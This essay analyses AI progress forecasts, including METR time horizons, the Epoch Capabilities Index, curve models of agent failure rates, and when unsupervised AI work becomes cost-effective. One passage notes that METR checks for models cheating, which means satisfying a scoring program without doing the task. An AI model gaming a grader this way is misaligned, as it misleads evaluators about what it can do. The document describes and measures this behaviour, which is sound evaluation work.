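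They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their simple extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

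Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff, so an error in either would affect more than one of them. The factor of 1.7 also depends on METR's guess about how much of the increase in speed is due to AI. If progress were 1.4 times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the factor would be about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar factor for this year, between 1.15 and 1.3. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

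Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating once it arrives. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't discover them without more computing. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the question "could still go either way".

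For office work, the type of task matters as much as the speed of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so we don't know how well it applies to messier work. AI research is also unusually tolerant of mistakes. A researcher can let AI try ten ideas, discard the nine that fail and still benefit, as long as the tests show which one worked. An accountant can't send out ten tax returns and discard the nine that are wrong, so AI could greatly speed up its own development while still making too many mistakes to file a return unchecked.

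## How fast AI systems are improving

AI's record is stronger evidence for rapid progress than transport's, because it includes a measured rate. The most quoted rate comes from METR's graph of time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A Google DeepMind engineer has described it as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

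### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. According to Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

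METR's staff then run an AI agent on each task six times. They also look for cheating, since a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

Next they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for stronger models, and β measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon h satisfies

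log₂ h = α/β, or h = 2^(α/β).

A hypothetical model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The formula gives it a 77% chance of success on a task a quarter of that length and a 23% chance on a task four times that length. If training raised α by 0.6, the horizon would double.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The line's slope gives the doubling time. Fithian points out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't guarantee that they will show exponential growth.

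#### What the number means

A model's 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task. The model can't necessarily work alone for that long, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

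The 50% success rate also averages over very different results on individual tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell which group a task belongs to from its length alone.

The people METR timed also started each task with no background on it. Someone who already knows a project may make the same change in much less time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

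### From seven months to less than four

METR first published the trend in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour. The table shows how its estimates of the doubling time have changed and the yearly growth each one implies.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
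| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models, on new tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January revision in which staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while the newest models scored higher, which made the trend steeper.

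The estimated doubling time therefore fell by about a fifth when METR changed the test. The 95% range around the new figure, 107 to 161 days, doesn't fully capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend, because nobody had fixed in advance which tasks should count.

The newest models soon outgrew this set as well. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes results becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. For example, correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models'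 horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore used harder tasks for their November report, which put the best public models at up to 27 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, calls this about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. He also notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

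The evidence that growth keeps accelerating is weaker than the table's doubling times suggest. November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than January's estimate for models since 2024. The time horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different tasks, so this rate is approximate, but it fits a fairly steady pace since 2024 at least as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

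#### How much depends on the human times

METR treats the time a task takes humans as a known number, although it may rest on two or three successful attempts. The November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, which made the ranges around the horizons 14% wider. It also found that the doubling time barely changed, while horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3.

METR's calculation also leaves out people who failed to finish a task. If three of four people finish in two hours and the fourth gives up after five, averaging only the successful times underestimates how long the task took the group. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR, however, suspects that it has overestimated the length of many long tasks, which would be an error in the opposite direction.

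ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias that would affect the trend itself. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished them sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, METR's time horizons for the newest models would be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

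### Tasks that need judgement

All of these figures come from tasks with checkable answers. METR's November report also included a few tasks without checkable answers, and the models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

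The models are getting better at designing tests. A year earlier METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though even their designs were evidently not good enough to use. METR has only a handful of tasks like this, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The results are evidence of improvement, but they don't provide a doubling time that could be used to project future progress.

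The likely reason for the gap is the way developers train their models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to supply for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. It is much harder to supply for a choice of research topic, where the result may not be clear for years. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its study of whether progress had sped up. The three measures that accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth tested models without access to tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on, and it showed no acceleration. (Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for it, so it could have missed one.)

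AI improves exponentially on more than checkable tasks. METR found similar trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly, and it expects them to vary by several powers of ten across all valuable work. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing.

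An office worker can therefore use the measured trend as a reasonable guide to AI progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, where the totals either match or don't. The trend is little help in predicting progress on tasks without checkable answers, like deciding whether a client's complaint deserves an apology.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't follow AI for long, because models eventually score close to 100% and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

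score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below scores 27% and a model two units above scores 88%. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the results at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that results from other models connect their tests.

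In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equaled less than two months of progress. The leader varied across versions of the index for individual fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1.

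Like time horizons, the index indicates that AI has been improving quickly and that progress sped up around 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent, because both draw heavily on coding and other work that a computer can score. A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good work in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

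### Whether the scale has equal units

The best score on the Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

METR's formula for the time horizon is h = 2^(α/β), where α is the strength of a model. If α rises by the same amount every year while β stays the same, h multiplies by the same factor every year. The same test results can therefore show steady progress when plotted as α and explosive growth when plotted as h. At recent rates, 14 points on Epoch's index correspond to about a tenfold rise in the horizon, or roughly four points for each doubling.

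To say that something improves exponentially, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount. Temperature has such a scale: a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, we can even call one thing twice as hot as another. Test scores can put people, or models, in order without showing how far apart they are. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten has probably done better at maths than someone who gets four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better at maths.

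Lewis thinks the Epoch index has the same problem in a less obvious form. Its S-curve treats the step from 27% to 50% as equal to the step from 50% to 73%, but this is an assumption, and other curves fit the data just as well. He admits that changing the curve would make little difference to the broad trend. He is more worried about the benchmarks, because people design them to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress were slowing down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements could still produce large gains in score. The index can correct for this only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. Lewis doubts that they all do, and suggests that the acceleration of 2024 might be an artefact that both measures share.

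#### How far time horizons escape the objection

Time horizons have an advantage over the index because they are measured in hours, which are real units with a true zero. An eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour one, whatever anybody assumes about intelligence. The claim that horizons have doubled every few months is therefore meaningful for the tasks METR used, and it could have turned out false.

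A doubling of the horizon doesn't mean that AI has become twice as capable. Lewis shows how odd the result would be if capability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, so the seven-hour gain would be a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5.

A more modest claim is that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step. Fithian found some support for this, since difficulty for AI rose fairly evenly with each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. But he measured difficulty with another model that uses an S-curve, so Lewis could raise the same objection to those units. His analysis also stops with the January tasks and can't show whether doublings remain equal beyond a day.

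Lewis's objection is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI gets twice as good every four months". It matters less for a forecast that models will complete 50-hour software tasks by a certain date, because that forecast needs only a stable trend in the horizon, whether or not the horizon measures intelligence. The weak point is inferring from the forecast how well AI will work for a particular use. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which getting from 99% to 99.99% correct may be all that counts, with scientific discovery, where even occasional success could be transformative. A tool that files tax returns unsupervised is much more like the autopilot.

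### The case for extending the line

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser argues for extrapolating from AI's recent progress. People notice mistakes in programs written by AI and conclude that it will never program as well as a person. But AI could hardly write programs at all a few years earlier, and Schrittwieser thinks these people are ignoring the rate of growth, as many did with COVID-19.

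His first piece of evidence was that METR's trend had held for new models. Models released in the months after March 2025 had horizons of more than two hours, slightly above the line METR had drawn before they existed. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the line to suit the results.

To show that the trend wasn't confined to software, he turned to GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time almost matched the experts, and newer models did better than older ones. GDPval covers some of the work that METR's original tasks leave out, although each task still has clear instructions and a single end product.

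Schrittwieser concluded that it would be very surprising if such a consistent trend suddenly stopped. He predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year. He expected models to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

The first prediction came true early by METR's measure, since Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. It is more doubtful as a statement about work, because METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's job, which involves other people and a lot of background knowledge. Whether the second prediction came true depends on which experts and tasks we choose. Models look close to experts on GDPval, but in Hong's November results the best of them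 still fell short in at least one real workplace.

Schrittwieser works for a company that benefits if people expect rapid progress, but his argument doesn't rely on inside information and anyone can check it. It also extrapolates a trend in the same technology by only two years, which is about what Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts support. The data are much less useful for predicting further ahead. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the January data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

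### Who underestimated AI

Schrittwieser complains that people's intuitions lag behind the trend. Benjamin Todd tested a similar claim in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts about AI.

The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

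Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still underestimated AI progress in mathematics. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

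These large errors are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast of rapid progress just because it sounds extreme, but they come from a period when progress sped up. Anyone who had extended METR's seven-month trend would also have been too low, so part of what Todd measured is an acceleration that few people saw coming, and a forecaster can't assume that another will follow. The revenue figure reflects how much customers were willing to pay, and mathematics is the field where checkable answers have helped AI most. Underestimates of revenue and mathematical ability don't show that people have also underestimated AI's judgement.

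The results for company leaders are harder to interpret. The leaders may have been nearly right because they could see unreleased models, or because people who sell AI tend to make optimistic forecasts and progress happened to be fast during these 18 months. A longer record that included a slowdown would help distinguish between these explanations.

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours came close to METR's November figure, which shows that carefully extending the trend could give a good forecast over the same year. Extending the growth since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she forecast more because recent growth might be faster. Her range was about 15 to 40 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a lower result and a one-in-five chance of a higher one.

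## From succeeding half the time to almost never failing

The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours, which means they fail at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. That failure rate is too high for them to work unsupervised on such tasks. They do much better on shorter tasks, and a rising horizon should make them more reliable at any given length. How much more reliable depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as tasks get shorter.

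### A half-life for AI agents

A simple answer comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so he gave each agent a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. If h is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

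S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Failures would follow this pattern if a long job were a chain of small steps and one failed step ruined the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 10 steps 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

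Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that an agent can do at a success rate p:

t = h × log₂(1/p).

For p = 0.99, the logarithm is about 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to a model with a 27-hour horizon. The last column assumes that horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

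| Success rate | Longest task now | Time until the limit reaches 27 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours | none |
| 80% | 8 hours 41 minutes | 6 months |
| 90% | 4 hours 6 minutes | 10 months |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 34 months |

Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, or a year at the current pace. Ord estimated two years, because horizons were doubling only every seven months when he wrote. To succeed at 27-hour tasks 99% of the time, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 1,860 hours, which is most of a working year.

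Some evidence suggests that horizons at different success rates grow at about the same rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The half-life model explains why, because in that model halving the chance of failing in each minute doubles every horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured them.

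### How much depends on the curve

The half-life model uses only the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon can test it. In 2025 the best AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close enough given the noise in the data.

The half-life model does much worse with Claude Opus 4.6. METR first reported horizons of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. After correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR now gives 11 hours 59 minutes at 50%, and its other figures imply about 70 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts nearly four hours at 80%. Opus 4.6 therefore failed at fairly short tasks far more often than a constant failure rate would suggest.

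METR's logistic curve can fit both horizons because its steepness can vary too. Rewritten in terms of the horizon h and a steepness s, it is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s).

The two corrected horizons give s ≈ 0.6. The 99% horizon, h/99^(1/s), is then 19 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under the half-life model.

Another option is the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

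S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

A Weibull curve with k = 1 is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The Weibull curve through the same two horizons has k ≈ 0.49 and a 99% horizon of 7 seconds.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life | 12 hours | 3 hours 51 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, same steepness for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 2 minutes |
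| Logistic, METR's standard fit | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 7 seconds |

The half-life row is the least believable because it misses the measured 80% horizon by so much. The others are hard to choose between. METR tested several curves by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting the results on the rest. The logistic curve with one steepness for every model did best, but METR's standard curve and the Weibull did about as well.

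Small changes in the data also make a large difference to the 99% horizon. With the horizons that METR first reported, the standard logistic curve puts it at 9 seconds, and a later correction of less than 20% to each horizon doubled that figure. METR's rough adjustment for noise in the human working times brings the two horizons closer together, to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, which raises the 99% horizon to about 70 seconds.

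A few failures on easy tasks have a particularly strong effect on the horizon estimates. METR refitted the curve after changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, and the implied 99% horizon rose from 19 seconds to about 4 minutes. To trust a 99% horizon, we would need to know whether the model really made those mistakes or some of the tasks were faulty.

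METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be much more sensitive to the method of analysis and to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect model can't score above 99%. METR wrote in its original paper that the data were too limited to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

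### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites new Weibull fits to METR's data, in which the shape parameter k was below 1 for every model and usually about 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. The fits persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that people's failure rate falls even more. He also noted that the Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and called such horizons "deeply uncertain".

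Even in METR's first data, the human results did not seem to fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord wrote in 2025 that a constant failure rate would give a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours. But twelve hours is eight half-lives, which would give only about 0.4%, so people were even further from his model than he thought.

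A falling failure rate would be good news for unattended work, since an agent that had got through the first hour could be trusted more in the second. But the same data can have another explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves are not enough to distinguish the two.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent will succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gave 75% at one hour would give only 5% at ten. The agent's failure rate on each kind of task never changes, but its overall failure rate seems to fall as it goes on because nearly all of its successes at ten hours are on easy tasks.

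Tests on more uniform tasks support this explanation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 attempts and compared how well several curves fitted the results for 36 combinations of model and task. A constant chance of failure at each step fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, strong models were almost perfect up to a certain task length, beyond which their success rate dropped sharply. This pattern would suit unattended work well, as long as the user knew that length and kept tasks well below it.

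#### When the same steps get harder

Both the half-life model and its Weibull version assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous answer by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, and the same 100 chains with 24 more steps added at the end. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but only 573 of 800 at the long one.

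The same thing happened in three further experiments with new chains. In one, which used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the share of attempts that got the first 48 steps right was 32 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused the largest part of the effect. These were small models doing artificial exercises, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. But the experiments show that a good record on short jobs doesn't guarantee the same accuracy at the start of a long one.

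Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data used repeated attempts at the same task to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. None of the main analyses showed the failure rate falling during a task, and for several leading models it appeared to rise. But this result also assumes that early steps are equally easy in short and long tasks. If long tasks are harder from the first step, the failure rate could appear to rise when it doesn't.

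For someone with one particular job to hand over, the mixture of tasks matters more than the shape of the average curve. If a model nearly always completes the one kind of work a firm does, that firm might already have a very reliable tool, while a firm with different work might find the same model useless. Neither firm can tell from a published time horizon which position it is in.

### Checking, retrying and recovering

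So far, one failed step has been enough to ruin a task. Checks along the way can change the sums dramatically.

A model with a half-life of 27 hours succeeds half the time at a 27-hour task. If the task divides into 27 one-hour parts, the model fails each part 2.5% of the time. If a perfect check follows each part and the model gets one retry after a failure, it will fail both tries at a part only about once in 1,560 times, so it will complete the whole task 98.3% of the time. A second retry raises this to 99.96%. Without checks, the model would need a horizon 40 times as long to reach 98.3%, which would take 19 months at the current pace.

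Zhao's arithmetic experiments include a small example of this. When the model received the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct middle value, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. But something other than the model had to supply that value.

Real checks miss some errors. If each check in the 27-hour task catches only 90% of errors, about 7% of finished tasks will contain an undetected error, however many retries the agent gets. Retries fix only the errors that a check has found, so once the agent can retry many times, its reliability depends on the quality of the check. Writing a program that has to pass a thorough set of tests is therefore much better suited to unattended work than writing a letter to a client.

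Retrying also works only if failure was partly bad luck. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. It always succeeded on half of the rest and always failed on the other half. If it has an even chance on the mixed third, a retry after each failure raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%, and even ten tries would raise it to only 67%. If attempts were independent, a single retry would raise it to 75%. Zhao cites a finding by Fithian and a co-author that in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a METR task had the same result. Independent attempts would have had the same result in about 60% of cases.

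Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes. If an agent repairs nine mistakes out of ten before they do any harm, its failure rate per hour falls to a tenth and its time horizon becomes ten times as long. METR's original paper reports that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The published horizons, including the 27 hours, already reflect such repairs, because METR's agents can use tools to test their work before they submit it. Only an outside check that METR's test lacked would improve on that figure.

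An agent can't retry some actions. It can rewrite a faulty program many times, but it can't unsend a letter or count on getting a payment back.

### What failure rate is low enough

A tool doesn't have to be perfect to work without a check. It has to fail so rarely that checking costs more than the errors it prevents. Suppose that a check costs $10 and catches every error, and that a missed error costs $2,000. Without checks, the expected cost of errors is $2,000 × p per task, where p is the failure rate. Skipping the check pays if

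p < 10/2,000 = 0.5%.

Checking 1,000 tasks would cost $10,000. A tool that fails 1% of the time would make ten errors, costing $20,000 in total, so checking is worthwhile. At a 0.1% failure rate, it would make one error costing $2,000, and checking would cost $8,000 more than it saved. If the person checking catches only 80% of errors, the break-even failure rate rises from 0.5% to 0.625%.

We can use the break-even rate to estimate when the trend would make checking unnecessary. The next table is for a software task that takes a person one hour, done by a model with a 27-hour horizon. We assume that the model's curve has the same shape as Opus 4.6's and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

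| Curve | Failure rate on a one-hour task now | Time until it falls below 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Logistic, same steepness for every model | 6% | 16 months |
| Logistic, METR's standard fit | 12% | 29 months |
| Weibull | 13% | 35 months |

If the trend continues, one-hour software tasks might pass this threshold in eight months to three years. The range is wide because a longer horizon reduces failures much less on some curves than on others. Doubling the horizon halves the failure rate on short tasks under the half-life model, but cuts it by only about a third on METR's standard curve.

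The failure rate might also never get that low. METR tried one curve in which a model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing at any task, however short. It based this on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time, though it didn't choose the figure carefully. If models do have such a minimum failure rate, the check would always be worth paying for at these prices, however long their time horizons became.

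#### When a mistake can't be undone

The break-even calculation uses the average cost of an error, and a few very bad errors can account for most of that average. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $2,000 each and the other costs $1 million, because the tool sent money to a thief or deleted records that had no backup. The average is then almost $12,000, and the break-even error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.08%. A firm that has seen only a dozen errors has probably never seen a $1 million one, so it will set its limit too high.

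Averages are an even worse guide when one error could end the business. If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the firm, skipping the checks on 1,000 tasks saves $10,000 but carries a 9.5% chance of ruin. A firm can make up for an ordinary loss with the savings from later tasks, but not if it has closed.

It therefore makes sense to limit what the tool may do alone action by action, rather than set one limit for the whole tool. A firm could let an agent prepare a tax return alone, because the draft does no harm until someone sends it, but require a person to approve the filing and the payment. This short check removes most of the danger, though the person must be able to spot an error in a return that looks finished.

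### Showing that failures are rare

Extending a trend can suggest when a tool might become reliable enough, but only a record of its work can show that it has. Suppose that a tool completes n independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

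p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 0.5%, the tool needs 600 clean tasks in a row, and to show that it is below 0.01%, it needs 30,000.

At $10 a check, 600 tasks cost $6,000 to verify, which many firms could afford. But a good tool can easily fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 600 tasks without an error. After one error, the firm needs about 950 tasks in total to show the same thing. To have a 90% chance of passing at the first attempt, the tool would have to fail less than once in 5,700 tasks, a rate far below the 0.5% limit.

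The tasks must also be independent and typical of the work to come. Running the same 60 tax returns ten times each doesn't amount to 600 independent trials, because a model tends to get the same result each time it repeats a return. And making no errors on simple returns in spring is weak evidence that the model will handle complicated ones in autumn.

For rare and serious harm, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars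 driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles.

Injuries are roughly seventy times as common as deaths, so a little under 4 million miles without an injury would allow the same comparison. Rare errors are also hard to measure in an office tool, though on a smaller scale. A firm can soon learn how often the tool mistypes a figure, but it may never process enough work to learn how often the tool would send a large payment to the wrong account.

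#### Why each new version weakens the evidence

A record of error-free trials applies only to the model version tested. A firm that handles 50 returns a week needs twelve weeks to collect 600 trials. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a firm that began testing Opus 4.5 on its release day would still have been testing it when Opus 4.6 came out.

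The old version's record still provides some evidence about the new one if the two tend to fail in similar ways. A cautious firm might treat each old trial as worth a quarter of a new one. The 600 tasks the old version completed without failure would then count as 150, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 2%. This discount is still needed when the new version has a higher average score, because a model can improve on most tasks and get worse at a few that the old one handled well.

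Software is easier to retest than a car. A firm can keep its 600 old returns, with the correct answers, and run a new model on all of them in about a day, whereas a new car has to be driven the same distance again unless a simulator can replace the road tests. The saved returns become less useful as tax rules change and as the firm adjusts its instructions to fix the errors they reveal. After enough adjustments, a perfect score shows mainly that the tool can handle those 600 returns, so the firm needs new ones to learn how well it will handle others.

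## How earlier machines came to run without a person watching

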